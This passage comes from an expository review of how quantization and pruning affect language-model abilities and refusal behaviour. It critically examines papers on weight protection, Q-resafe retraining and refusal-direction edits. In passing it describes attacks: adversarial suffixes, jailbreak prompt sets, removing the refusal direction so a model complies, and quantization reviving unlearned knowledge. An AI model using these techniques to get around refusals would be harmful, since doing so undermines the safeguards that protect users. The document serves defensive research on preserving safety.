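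At three bits, a more practical setting, TaCQ keeps 91% of the original accuracy on GSM8K, 89% on Spider and 95% on MMLU. (Xiao and colleagues give 96% for MMLU, which is consistent with the slightly higher accuracy in their ablation.) But its lead over competing methods is also much smaller. TaCQ beats SliM-LLM by 0.8 points on GSM8K, where the two methods' results varied by 1.6 and 2.2 points between runs, so that lead could be due to chance. The 1.3-point lead on MMLU is more convincing because results there varied by at most 0.4 points.

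SpQR and SqueezeLLM did no better than unprotected GPTQ at two bits. SpQR's result was partly due to its settings. It quantizes weights in groups of 16, each with its own grid, and the grids take up so much space that its ordinary weights had to be reduced to one bit to fit the budget. Xiao and colleagues therefore ran a separate comparison on GSM8K in which SpQR and TaCQ both used groups of 16, and TaCQ still did better.

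The pattern at two bits was the same on a second model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The protected model scored 47.1% on GSM8K, compared with 29.8% for SliM-LLM and 81.0% for the uncompressed model. At three bits, protection no longer gave the best score on every test. Unprotected GPTQ scored slightly higher on MMLU's science and technology questions (66.6% against 66.2%), and SliM-LLM scored higher on the humanities questions (67.1% against 65.7%).

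Larger models seem to lose less accuracy when compressed to two bits. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored 72.5% on MMLU with TaCQ, compared with 62.5% for SliM-LLM and 82.5% uncompressed. It kept 88% of its accuracy with TaCQ, while the 7B model kept 76%. The uncompressed 7B model scores 73.9%, about the same as the compressed 32B model, but takes up more memory. Xiao and colleagues tested the 32B model only on MMLU. The compressed 32B model might compare less well on GSM8K or Spider, because on Llama, accuracy fell much more on tasks that require writing an answer than on multiple choice.

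### How much of the saving comes from the calibration data?

TaCQ uses the task's examples both to choose which weights to protect and to calibrate GPTQ, so a good result could come from either use.

Xiao and colleagues ran unprotected GPTQ with two kinds of calibration data, which partly separates the effect of calibration from that of protection. At three bits, GPTQ scores 17.5% on GSM8K when calibrated on general web text and 52.0% when calibrated on GSM8K problems. Adding protection raises the score to 67.1%. Of the 50 points gained, about 35 came from changing the calibration text and 15 from protection. On MMLU the split is more even, with 10.6 points from calibration and 7.0 from protection.

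At two bits, by contrast, calibrating on GSM8K raises unprotected GPTQ only from 2.0% to 2.9%, so almost all of the gain comes from protecting weights. At four bits, neither calibrating on GSM8K nor protecting weights can add much. GPTQ scores 62.6% with web text and 65.0% with GSM8K, and at eight bits the difference is 0.1 points.

This split is only approximate because Xiao and colleagues never chose the weights on GSM8K and then calibrated GPTQ on web text. Without that run, we can't tell how much the protected set would save by itself. Testing whether a particular set of weights matters for a behaviour would require holding the calibration data fixed and changing only the set.

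The choice of calibration data can also protect a task during pruning, because it affects which weights the method keeps, and it takes no extra memory. SparseGPT and Wanda normally use general web text to decide which weights to remove. Von Rad and colleagues used a mixture of mathematics problems and science questions instead. When they pruned half the weights in Llama-3.1-8B, this change raised GSM8K accuracy from 36.9% to 55%, and the knowledge scores did not drop substantially.

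With quantization, the same change left reasoning roughly where it was and hurt general ability. In one quantized model, accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible continuation of an everyday scene, dropped from 79.55% to 54.57%. That model had no protected weights, so if a model protected for mathematics did badly at everyday reasoning, the calibration text would be the first thing to check.

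### What happens to tasks that nobody chose

In one experiment that bears directly on off-target loss, Xiao and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MMLU's humanities questions. They chose the protected weights and calibrated the quantizer using one of three sources: other humanities questions, science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) questions, or Wikipedia articles. The uncompressed model scores 63.4%.

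| Source of examples | 2 bits, unprotected | 2 bits, TaCQ | 3 bits, unprotected | 3 bits, TaCQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanities | 26.08 | 47.98 | 51.20 | 60.23 |
| STEM | 25.06 | 37.60 | 44.88 | 59.86 |
| Wikipedia | 24.72 | 31.16 | 41.66 | 56.48 |

At two bits, a model prepared for STEM scores about 10 points lower on the humanities than one prepared for the humanities, and a model prepared on Wikipedia scores about 17 points lower. At three bits, the gap shrinks to 0.4 points for STEM, which is well within the variation between runs, and to just under 4 points for Wikipedia.

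The unprotected results suggest that the two-bit penalty does not come from protecting one task at the expense of others. At three bits, unprotected GPTQ loses 6 points when its calibration data switches from the humanities to STEM, and 9.5 when it switches to Wikipedia, so protecting weights made the model less sensitive to a mismatch. Even protecting weights chosen on Wikipedia gave a better humanities score (56.5%) than an unprotected model calibrated on humanities data (51.2%).

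Protecting weights chosen for STEM improves performance on the humanities compared with no protection, but less than protecting weights chosen for the humanities does. This fits the earlier suggestion that many of the protected weights help with text in general. At two bits, there is more damage for the few protected weights to limit, and choosing the right ones for the task matters more.

Losses could be much larger than in this table when the tasks have less in common. STEM and humanities questions come from the same exam and use the same format, so a weight that helps the model pick one of four letters will help with both. Xiao and colleagues did not protect a model for SQL and then test it on arithmetic, or protect it for arithmetic and then test it on conversation.

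Using general text to choose which weights to protect doesn't solve the problem at two bits either. When Xiao and colleagues did this with web text on the base version of Llama-3-8B, perplexity on Wikipedia articles (lower is better) rose from 6.14 to 17.66. Unprotected GPTQ reached 410.63, but the protected model still predicted ordinary prose much less well than the original. At three bits, its perplexity was 7.53.

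### Giving whole layers more bits

Task-Aware Quantization (TAQ), from *You Had One Job* (LeVi, Lapid and colleagues, 2025), protects whole layers instead of individual weights. It ranks the layers using 512 prompts from the target task, then gives the top quarter eight bits per weight and the rest four.

LeVi and colleagues rank layers in two main ways, neither of which needs the correct answers to the prompts. TAQ-IS ranks a layer higher if the residual-stream vectors after it spread over many directions, which they take as a sign that the layer carries more information, and if the values vary little. TAQ-KL, which is closer to a causal test, adds random noise roughly as large as one step of a four-bit grid to one layer's output and measures how much the model's next-token probabilities change.

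The table shows percentage accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The most informative row is a control in which LeVi and colleagues gave the extra bits to the last quarter of the layers, regardless of the task.

| | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 37.5 | 33.2 | 41.1 | 42.5 |
| AWQ, 4 bits throughout | 9.9 | 23.5 | 29.2 | 41.6 |
| Last quarter of layers at 8 bits | 25.1 | 31.4 | 38.5 | 41.0 |
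| TAQ-IS | 30.8 | 33.4 | 38.0 | 41.6 |
| TAQ-KL | 28.0 | 35.4 | 39.1 | 42.5 |
| All layers at 8 bits | 37.1 | 33.1 | 40.7 | 42.1 |

On Qwen2.5-7B, TAQ-KL beats AWQ by 12 points, but the control already beats AWQ by 8. AWQ also rounds weights differently, so those 8 points don't come purely from the extra bits. Choosing the layers by task, using whichever of the two rankings did better, adds 5.7 points to the control on Qwen2.5-3B and 4.0 on Qwen2.5-7B, but only 0.6 and 1.5 on the other two models. With 2,048 test questions, each of these scores has a standard error of about one point, so the last two gains may be noise.

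The same uncertainty applies to the more surprising result that Qwen2.5-7B scores two points higher when compressed with TAQ-KL than when uncompressed. LeVi and colleagues suggest that compressing irrelevant layers may filter out noise. Chance is a simpler explanation, since TAQ-IS's score on this model also differs by more than a point between their main results (33.35%) and a later table (34.62%), with what appear to be the same settings.

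TAQ's best version also beat or nearly matched SliM-LLM on all four models in a test of code understanding. That comparison included a third ranking, TAQ-O, which uses the correct answers and keeps the chosen layers at 16 bits, so it takes considerably more memory. The sizes given for SliM-LLM are also hard to reconcile, because on Qwen2.5-7B it uses more bits per weight than TAQ-IS but has a smaller file.

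On TriviaQA, which asks for facts without offering options, at least one competing method gave more exactly correct answers than TAQ on each of the four models. Three of these results are hard to interpret because the uncompressed models score so low. Qwen2-7B, for example, scores 0.7% uncompressed and 14.8% after compression with AWQ, which must have more to do with how the model phrases its answers than with what it knows. The result for Gemma-2-9B is easier to interpret, with scores of 62.1% uncompressed, 61.2% with SliM-LLM and 61.0% with TAQ-KL, so TAQ lost by only 0.2 percentage points.

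The choice of protected layers depends little on the task. Across five models, 87.5% of the layers got the same number of bits whichever of the three tasks supplied the prompts. Protecting a random quarter of the layers for each task would have given a match of about 44%. The layers that changed were mostly near the beginning and end of the model.

LeVi and colleagues then ranked the layers of Qwen2.5-7B once, using a mixture of prompts from all three tasks, and tested the result on each task. The mixed ranking beat the task-specific rankings on all three: 49.6% against 47.2% on code, 34.3% against 33.4% on MMLU-Pro, and 17.1% against 12.6% on TriviaQA. They suspect that the single-task rankings had overfitted to their prompts. This was one run on one model, but it is evidence against targeting layer-level protection at a single task. At four to eight bits, a general-purpose choice of layers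 may serve the chosen task just as well and also protect the others.

Calibrating on the target task alone was unreliable in their experiments as well. When they gave AWQ only TriviaQA examples instead of a mixture, Llama-3.1 improved from 53.4% to 55.7%, but Microsoft's Phi-4 fell from 2.3% to 0.7%. Phi-4 scores 43.2% uncompressed, so AWQ broke it with either set of examples. The mixture was also four times as large, which may have improved its results.

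### Protecting one layer in a reasoning model

Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps, and the results above suggest that these are among the first things to suffer. Zhang and colleagues looked for the weights that matter most to such chains in R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the 8-billion-weight sibling of the model they pruned. They picked four habits of reasoning models, among them backtracking, where the model abandons one approach and tries another. GPT-4o marked the passages showing each habit in 120 of the model's outputs. For each weight matrix they then computed

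importance = |(average output in those passages − average output overall) · gradient|

after rescaling the difference to a standard length. This has the same form as attribution patching, a difference multiplied by a gradient, but here the difference is between one kind of passage and the model's writing in general.

The up projection in the MLP of layer 32, the last layer, scored highest. This matrix holds 0.7% of the model's weights. Each MLP in a Llama model has three weight matrices. The "up" and "gate" projections read from the residual stream, and the "down" projection writes back to it.

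To check the scores, Zhang and colleagues rounded one matrix at a time to three bits and left the rest of the model unchanged. They measured average accuracy on AIME 2024 and two tests of reasoning about logic and time.

| Matrix rounded to 3 bits | Rank by importance | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 65.2 |
| Up projection, layer 32 | First of all | 48.9 |
| Gate projection, layer 32 | Second in its layer | 54.2 |
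| Value projection (attention), layer 32 | Last in its layer | 63.6 |
| Up projection, layer 31 | Second among up projections | 55.9 |
| Up projection, layer 1 | Last among up projections | 50.5 |

The top-ranked matrix was the most damaging to round. But the up projection in layer 1 was a close second, and rounding it did the most harm on AIME. It ranks last of its kind, so a protected set based on these scores would leave it out.

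To test protection, they quantized the whole model to three bits with AWQ, then restored the original 16-bit weights of the last layer's MLP, about 2% of the total.

| | AIME 2024 | Logic (FOLIO) | Time (Temporal Sequences) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 42.2 | 71.9 | 81.5 | 65.2 |
| 3 bits, unprotected | 10.0 | 59.6 | 68.4 | 46.0 |
| 3 bits, last MLP protected | 16.7 | 67.0 | 74.0 | 52.6 |

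Protection recovered about a third of the lost accuracy on average, more on the logic test and only a fifth on AIME. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the gain there is two more correct answers per run. The protected model beat every other three-bit version of this model that Zhang and colleagues tried by at least 4.8 points. But the comparison doesn't include a version with a different 2% of the weights restored, so we can't tell from it how much the choice of layer mattered. Storing all the weights at four bits with AWQ gave 66.6% and removed the loss altogether.

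Rounding the last up projection alone lowers the score by 16.3 points, and quantizing the entire model lowers it by 19.2. Yet restoring that matrix and the rest of its MLP in the quantized model recovered only 6.6 points. Part of the gap arises because the single-matrix test used plain rounding, which is cruder than AWQ. Even so, the damage from compressing one part alone is a poor estimate of how much protecting it will save when everything around it is damaged too.

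### Protecting attention heads' access to earlier text

A related form of protection applies to attention heads and leaves the weights unchanged. While generating text, a transformer caches vectors for each earlier token, which its attention heads will need if a later token attends back to that token. This cache grows with the text, and in long documents it takes up a lot of memory on top of the memory used by the weights.

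DuoAttention and RazorAttention, both from 2024, keep the full cache only for retrieval heads, which regularly fetch information from far back in the text. Most other heads attend mainly to recent tokens and the first few. For all the other heads, DuoAttention stores only the first few tokens and the latest ones, while RazorAttention also merges the discarded tokens into a single substitute. Both methods compress only the cache, so the weights keep their precision and the model file stays the same size.

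Protecting the heads used for retrieval may not be enough to preserve reasoning. *Semantic Integrity Matters* (2025) compares the two kinds of task in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct under the same cache compression. With the cache cut to 10% of its size, performance on long-document tasks remained fairly stable, but accuracy on GSM8K fell sharply when the prompt contained many worked examples (about 4,000 tokens in total). In another arithmetic test, milder compression that kept 80% or 90% of the cache lowered accuracy by only about 1.5% on average across five methods. The two methods in the 10% comparison, H2O and ChunkKV, choose which tokens to keep and don't exempt particular heads, so the comparison is only indirect evidence about DuoAttention and RazorAttention. It does suggest testing protected retrieval heads on arithmetic as well as on finding facts in long documents.

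## Can protection preserve refusal, safety and fairness?

The experiments so far tested skills such as arithmetic and writing database queries. Developers also train chat models to refuse harmful requests, usually after the model has learned to predict text. This later training often changes each weight only slightly, and rounding can erase those changes.

### Small training changes on a coarse grid

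Suppose the weights in a row range from −0.2 to 0.2. A four-bit grid over that range has 15 steps of about 0.027 each, and two neighbouring values on it are 0.093 and 0.120. Safety training might move one weight from 0.100 to 0.102. Both values round to 0.093, so the change disappears. Another weight might move from 0.106 to 0.108, past the midpoint between the two grid values. It then rounds to 0.120, and the change becomes about 13 times as large as the one training made.

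If the weights lie evenly between grid values, a change of 0.002 moves a weight past a rounding midpoint about 7.5% of the time, and rounding erases the change otherwise. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) argues that quantizing a model can bring back knowledge that developers had trained it to suppress because weights from before and after that training can round to the same values.

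On average, however, the change survives rounding. When 7.5% of the weights move by 0.027 and the others don't change, the mean change is still 0.002. If training pushed thousands of weights in directions that work together, most of their combined effect can remain after rounding, with some noise added. The arithmetic is a reason to worry about refusal, but it takes experiments to find out whether a model loses it.

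### Protecting 60% of the weights

Al Hakim and colleagues tested their method, Critical Weight Protection (January 2026), on three chat models with 7 to 8 billion weights each. They ranked the weights by how much more each one matters to safety and fairness than to general text, kept the top 60% at 16 bits, and used AWQ to round the rest to four. TaCQ protected about 0.35% of weights. Protecting 60% brings the average to at least 11.2 bits per weight, so the model is larger than one stored at eight bits throughout.

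Three of their safety tests consist of harmful prompts. Do-Not-Answer has 939 English instructions that a model should refuse. HEx-PHI has 300 English prompts, and for each one the researchers sampled replies under 49 settings and kept the worst. MultiJail has 315 prompts in each of several languages, and the researchers used the English, Korean and Arabic versions. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers for the first two tests, so lower is better, and the percentage of safe answers for MultiJail, so higher is better.

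| Model | Version | Do-Not-Answer | HEx-PHI | MultiJail, English | MultiJail, Korean | MultiJail, Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | Original | 5.4 | 9.3 | 92.9 | 50.9 | 57.1 |
| | AWQ | 8.0 | 8.7 | 93.7 | 45.3 | 56.0 |
| | Protected | 6.6 | 9.3 | 92.5 | 54.5 | 62.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Original | 6.1 | 9.7 | 83.3 | 15.2 | 31.9 |
| | AWQ | 6.0 | 9.0 | 80.6 | 9.6 | 24.7 |
| | Protected | 4.3 | 7.3 | 90.3 | 66.1 | 89.1 |
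| Qwen-2.5-7B | Original | 3.2 | 12.7 | 87.1 | 81.3 | 81.4 |
| | AWQ | 3.6 | 14.0 | 87.7 | 80.2 | 77.6 |
| | Protected | 3.3 | 10.0 | 88.6 | 90.1 | 89.1 |

Gemma's results on Do-Not-Answer look like preservation. AWQ raised the share of harmful answers from 5.4% to 8.0%, and protection lowered it to 6.6%, reversing a little over half of the increase. But in 11 of the 15 comparisons, the protected model did better than the original model, which preserving the original weights can't explain.

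The method also works with another quantizer, GPTQ, at least on Qwen. GPTQ lowered Qwen's accuracy on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test about safety, from 80.4% to 78.1%, and protection raised it to 80.7%. On HEx-PHI, GPTQ raised the share of harmful answers from 12.7% to 15.0%, and protection reduced it to 13.7%. Both protected scores are close to the original model's, as expected if protection preserves the model's behavior.

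The fairness results are harder to interpret because AWQ did little damage. On StereoSet, where 50% means no preference for stereotyped continuations, Llama scored 49.8% before compression, 50.4% with AWQ and 50.0% with protection. With 2,122 test items, each score has a standard error of about one point. In a question-answering test in English, Spanish, Dutch and Turkish, all three models were close to neutral before compression, and neither AWQ nor protection changed their scores much.

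If a model is already biased, protecting it may preserve the bias. On CrowS-Pairs, which also compares stereotyped sentences with less stereotyped ones, the original Llama preferred the stereotype 65.1% of the time in English. AWQ reduced this to 64.3%, and protection left it at 64.6%.

The largest apparent recovery was on Jigsaw, which tests whether a model recognises toxic comments equally well when they mention different groups. Gemma's score fell from 0.487 to 0.412 with AWQ and rose to 0.477 with protection. Random guessing would give about 0.5, so the model couldn't do the task even before compression. The scores are also in doubt, because the appendix gives the uncompressed Gemma 0.580 on the same measure. The discrepancy is larger for Llama, with 0.739 in the main results and 0.567 in the appendix.

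### An improvement that preservation can't explain

The largest gain in the table is Llama's in Korean, where it gives 66.1% safe answers with 60% of its weights protected, compared with 15.2% in the original model and 9.6% with AWQ. It is strange that partial protection scores far above both, since protecting none of the weights gives the AWQ result and protecting all of them would give back the original model.

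In an appendix, Al Hakim and colleagues report that their judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, labelled 26.3% of the original model's Korean replies unsafe and 58.1% invalid, meaning unnatural or unrelated to the prompt. If the protected model had refused every prompt that the original answered unsafely and otherwise behaved the same, about 42% of its replies would have been safe. The other 25 or so points of the Korean result must come from prompts to which the original gave an invalid reply. By the same calculation, at least 36 points of the Arabic result must also come from such prompts.

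So the protected model must have produced sensible replies in Korean and Arabic much more often than the original did. The paper does not explain this, and its breakdown of invalid replies covers the original and all the plain quantized versions but not the protected one. The 51-point jump is far too large to be explained by the instability of the original's score, which had a standard deviation of 6.4 points over three runs.

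A difference in how the researchers ran the models, such as the prompt format or sampling settings, could explain the result. The protected model may also have switched languages. The judge's instructions count any refusal as safe and include no rule about language, so a short refusal in English might have passed. Rounding only the weights that matter least to safety may also have made the model more likely to refuse requests of any kind.

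That last possibility needs a test with harmless prompts. The researchers ran one in English, AlpacaEval, in which a judge compares a model's answers to ordinary requests with those of an older model. Llama's win rate rose from 66.8% to 74.4% with protection, so it wasn't refusing everything. But plain AWQ also raised the win rate, to 72.1%. A coarser copy of a model shouldn't beat the original by five points, so this again suggests some difference between the runs. The researchers ran no such test in Korean or Arabic.

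The appendices don't include the obvious control, which is to protect a random 60% of the weights. If that gave similar scores, the ranking would have contributed little. The appendices do include an inverted fairness ranking, which protects weights that matter to general text but not to fairness. With this ranking, Gemma scored 51.6% on StereoSet, compared with 50.5% for plain AWQ and 50.1% for the original model. This is some evidence that the choice of weights matters, but the difference is about one point on one model, and the researchers didn't run the inverted ranking for safety.

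In a similar experiment, *Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) kept safety-critical weights at 16 bits and rounded the others to four, then attacked the models by varying how they sampled replies. In one setting, the uncompressed Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers to 29.8% of prompts. Compressing it with AWQ raised this to 37.1%, and protection brought it down to 30.6%. For Gemma-7B-Instruct the figures were 9.4%, 15.2% and 9.8%. Across all six settings, each protected model stayed within 1.3 points of its original. We would expect this if protection preserves refusal, and it is better evidence than a jump to 66%, though *Q-resafe* didn't test protecting a random set of weights either.

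### Protecting fewer weights

Al Hakim and colleagues repeated some tests on Llama with 40% and 20% of the weights protected. They also tried choosing the protected weights by SNIP score (weight times gradient), as Chen and colleagues had. Their own score appears in the table as "contrastive".

| Weights kept at 16 bits | SafetyBench, % correct (contrastive) | Do-Not-Answer, % harmful (contrastive) | Do-Not-Answer, % harmful (SNIP) | HEx-PHI, % harmful (contrastive) | HEx-PHI, % harmful (SNIP) |
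|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (original) | 76.5 | 6.1 | 6.1 | 9.7 | 9.7 |
| 60% | 75.7 | 4.3 | 3.8 | 7.3 | 8.3 |
| 40% | 76.1 | 5.1 | 4.0 | 7.0 | 8.0 |
| 20% | 73.8 | 4.8 | 3.4 | 6.7 | 9.3 |
| None (AWQ) | 75.9 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 9.0 | 9.0 |

With 20% of the weights stored more precisely, accuracy on SafetyBench falls to 73.8%, two points below plain AWQ. The test has 11,434 questions, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. It is odd that extra precision makes the model worse. Holding some weights out may interfere with AWQ's rescaling, or may leave errors in the other weights that would otherwise have cancelled. Changing how heavily general importance counted against a weight made almost no difference, with accuracy at 20% staying between 73.7% and 74.0%.

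The choice between SNIP and the score proposed by Al Hakim and colleagues depends on which test one cares about, although they conclude that theirs chooses better weights overall. SNIP does better on Do-Not-Answer at every size of protected set, by 0.5 to 1.3 points. Their score does better on HEx-PHI, but at 60% and 40% it leads by only three prompts out of 300. At 20% it leads by eight prompts and also does better on the two fairness tests.

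These results don't show that safety depends on a small circuit. Some of the gains persist at 20%, but that is still over 1.5 billion weights, many of which probably support other abilities too.

### Choosing what to keep for each prompt

A model may need its refusal circuits only for some prompts. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (Patel, Gervacio and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes Alignment-Aware Probe Pruning, which chooses what to prune while the model is running. It extends the earlier Probe Pruning method.

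Both methods remove channels. A channel here is one input to the matrix that an attention block or MLP uses to write to the residual stream, together with the column of weights that multiplies that input. Probe Pruning runs a small selection of token vectors a few layers ahead to see which channels are active. It scores each channel by combining this activity with activity recorded earlier on general text and the size of the channel's weights, then skips the lowest-scoring channels.

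Patel and colleagues also record how active each channel is on harmful prompts and on benign ones. When new prompts arrive, they turn the channels' activity into shares that add up to 1 and compare these with the two stored profiles using KL divergence:

divergence = sum over channels of p · log(p / q)

Here p is a channel's share of the current activity and q is its share in the stored profile. Suppose two channels have 70% and 30% of the current activity. If their shares are 60% and 40% in the profile for harmful prompts, and 30% and 70% in the profile for benign ones, the divergence is 0.02 from the first profile and 0.34 from the second. The current prompts therefore look harmful, and the method should protect the safety channels.

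The paper's diagram shows it this way. The paper's written rule has the opposite sign, so it would protect those channels when the prompts look benign. This is presumably a mistake.

Once the method detects harmful prompts, it protects the channels that were most active on past harmful prompts. With 1,000 channels and a pruning ratio of 30%, it keeps 700 channels, including 300 protected ones and 400 chosen by the usual score. Ordinary Probe Pruning also keeps 700, so the two methods do about the same amount of computation.

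Patel and colleagues tested this on WildJailbreak, which contains prompts written to get around refusals. At a pruning ratio of 30%, one model refused 57% of the time with their method, 38% with Probe Pruning and 32% when they pruned channels at random. The gain over Probe Pruning is 19 percentage points, or 50% in relative terms. On the other two models the relative gains were 37% and 13%. (The text names Llama-2-7B-chat for both the 50% and the 37%, so one of these presumably belongs to Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The 13% is for Gemma-3-12B-IT.)

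More refusals are an improvement only if the model still answers harmless prompts, so the researchers also measured how accurately the pruned models distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones, using the unpruned model as the standard.

| | Llama-2-7B-chat, Probe Pruning | Llama-2-7B-chat, alignment-aware | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, Probe Pruning | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, alignment-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
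| Accuracy, 15% pruned | 0.702 | 0.808 | 0.891 | 0.916 |
| Accuracy, 30% pruned | 0.624 | 0.741 | 0.820 | 0.858 |
| False acceptance, 15% pruned | 0.290 | 0.201 | 0.058 | 0.050 |
| False acceptance, 30% pruned | 0.313 | 0.254 | 0.169 | 0.092 |

The alignment-aware version is better throughout, but the pruned Llama still falls well short of the unpruned model. The paper's text and table differ on some of the Llama results at 30%. The text gives Probe Pruning's accuracy as 0.575, for example, which would make the improvement larger.

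Random pruning is a weak control for this method because it removes channels without regard to any ability. Two other controls would be more informative. Reserving a random 30% of the channels would test whether the choice of channels matters, and reserving the harmful-prompt channels for every prompt would test whether detecting harmful prompts adds anything. The harmful-prompt channels are also chosen only because they are active on harmful prompts. Some may help the model refuse, but others may just detect the topic or help the model comply.

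The experiments used batches of 20 prompts, and the method appears to pool activity across a batch. If so, it might miss one harmful prompt among 19 harmless ones. The method saves computation but not memory, because the model has to keep every channel available in case later prompts need it.

### Retraining the critical weights

Chen and colleagues' main method, Q-resafe, does the reverse by changing the critical weights after quantization and leaving the less critical ones alone.

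The researchers start with a quantized model and, for each prompt in a set, collect one reply from it and one from the original model. They then train the quantized model with direct preference optimization, a method that makes one reply more probable relative to another. They always treat the original model's reply as the preferred one, without checking whether it is safer. Training can change only the weights with the highest SNIP scores, which the researchers recompute every 1,000 steps. Finally, they round the changes to keep the whole model at low precision. At four bits, Llama-2-7B-Chat takes up 3.5 gigabytes after this treatment, compared with 12.6 for the original.

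The next table shows the effect of varying the share of weights that training could change in Llama-2-7B-Chat at four bits. The training prompts are ordinary, harmless conversations. MT-Bench scores general helpfulness from 1 to 10.

| Share of weights retrained | Harmful answers (%) | Training time (GPU-hours) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.6 | 2.1 | 7.3 |
| 80% | 1.6 | 1.8 | 7.2 |
| 60% | 1.8 | 1.2 | 7.1 |
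| 40% | 5.5 | 0.8 | 6.8 |
| 20% | 13.9 | 0.5 | 6.6 |
| None | 42.2 | – | 6.4 |

Retraining brings the compressed model close to the uncompressed model's rate of 0.3% harmful answers. The rate jumps to 42.2% in the last row, the only one with no training at all, so the jump is weak evidence for Chen and colleagues' claim that identifying safety-critical weights is important. Retraining every weight, which requires no identification, gives the best result. Retraining only the selected 60% saves nearly half the training time with almost no loss of safety, which is useful, but a random 60% might have done as well.

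Retraining evidently also teaches the model something new, beyond repairing the damage from quantization. After 60% of its weights are retrained, the quantized model scores 7.1 for helpfulness on MT-Bench, compared with 6.65 for the uncompressed model.

### Restoring refusal through its direction

Researchers can also look for the signal that leads a model to refuse in its residual stream, rather than in its weights. Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that a single direction there largely controls refusal in many chat models. They computed it by subtracting the model's average vector over harmless prompts from its average over harmful ones. Removing this direction from the model's vectors makes it comply with harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones.

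Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, found this direction in every compressed version of Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct they tested, and removing or adding it had the expected effect. Quantization hardly changed it. With AWQ and LLM.int8(), the cosine similarity between the directions before and after quantization was at least 0.99 on both models, where 1 means the vectors point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles.

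Pruning half the weights changed the direction much more. The next table shows the direction's similarity to the original alongside the share of harmful requests that succeeded. Some requests included an adversarial suffix, a string of text that attackers append to make a model comply. For Wanda, the researchers used either harmful requests with refusals or ordinary instructions as calibration data.

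| Model | Pruning | Similarity to original direction | Plain requests (% successful) | With suffix (% successful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | None | – | 16 | 9 |
| | Wanda, refusals | 0.35 | 17 | 13 |
| | Wanda, ordinary instructions | 0.54 | 17 | 24 |
| | Smallest weights | 0.34 | 60 | 35 |
| Llama-3-8B | None | – | 1 | 1 |
| | Wanda, refusals | 0.73 | 1 | 4 |
| | Wanda, ordinary instructions | 0.90 | 4 | 13 |

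Chhabra and Khalili conclude that the change in direction explains why pruned models are less safe than quantized ones. Their results don't support this well. In both models, Wanda changed the direction more when calibrated on refusals than on ordinary instructions, yet the model calibrated on refusals was at least as safe. The similarity scores may also be misleading, because the procedure picks whichever layer and token position gives the most effective direction. For most of the pruned models, this choice differed from the original model's, so the scores compare vectors from different parts of the model. In Llama-3-8B calibrated on ordinary instructions, where the layer and position stayed the same, the similarity was 0.90.

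The comparison of calibration data may be the more useful result. Calibrating on a behaviour helps protect it, as with GSM8K in the previous section.

To restore refusal, the researchers edit the pruned model in the layer that the original direction came from. For each matrix W there that writes to the residual stream, they compute

new W = W + α · r · rᵀ · W

where r is the original model's refusal direction, rᵀ is the same vector laid out as a row, and α is 0.01 for the MLP and 0.02 for attention. Whatever the matrix writes along r, the edited version writes more of it, while the rest of its output stays the same.

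The edit made the pruned models safer, though they remained less safe than the originals in several tests. For Llama-2-7B pruned with Wanda using ordinary instructions, successful attacks with a suffix fell from 24 in 100 to about 14. For the version pruned by removing its smallest weights, successful attacks without a suffix fell from 60 in 100 to about 48. Accuracy on five standard tests changed by at most two points, but those tests are multiple choice, so they wouldn't show whether the model had started refusing harmless requests. The edit also fills in weights that pruning had set to zero, so the edited layer loses some of its compression.

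The approaches in this section differ in what they leave alone:

| Method | Held fixed | Changed |
|---|---|---|
| Critical Weight Protection (Al Hakim and colleagues) | The top-ranked 60% of weights, at 16 bits | The other weights, rounded to 4 bits |
| Alignment-Aware Probe Pruning (Patel and colleagues) | All weight values, and the reserved channels when prompts look harmful | Which other channels the model uses for the current prompts |
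| Q-resafe (Chen and colleagues) | The less critical weights, as quantized | The critical weights, retrained and rounded again |
| Refusal-direction edit (Chhabra and Khalili) | Every layer but one in the pruned model | The matrices in one layer that write to the residual stream |

Only Critical Weight Protection and Alignment-Aware Probe Pruning are protection methods in the sense used here. The other two repair a model after compression has damaged it. Both repair methods used the original model in these experiments, though Chen and colleagues suggest that Q-resafe could use another well-aligned model if the original is unavailable.

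### How much is there to protect?

Plain four-bit quantization often does little harm to safety. In tests by Al Hakim and colleagues, AWQ changed the results on harmful English prompts by less than three points for every model, and five of the nine changes were improvements. They also cite earlier studies with mixed findings, including one in which moderate quantization made models harder to trick into harmful answers. Chhabra and Khalili found that refusal directions were nearly unchanged in quantized models, which also suggests little harm, but they didn't report how often attacks on those models succeeded.

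Results in other languages look worse. AWQ lowered the share of safe answers in Korean and Arabic for all three models, though not always because harmful answers increased. In Arabic, Llama's share of unsafe answers fell from 21.4% to 11.1% while its share of invalid ones rose from 46.0% to 63.8%, as the model became less able to answer at all. Gemma did become less safe in Korean, where its share of unsafe answers rose from 40.8% to 45.0%.

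Automatic classifiers can mistake invalid answers for harmful ones. SmoothQuant, an eight-bit method, broke Gemma so badly that about 99% of its answers on MultiJail were invalid. The classifiers for Do-Not-Answer and HEx-PHI counted all its answers as harmful.

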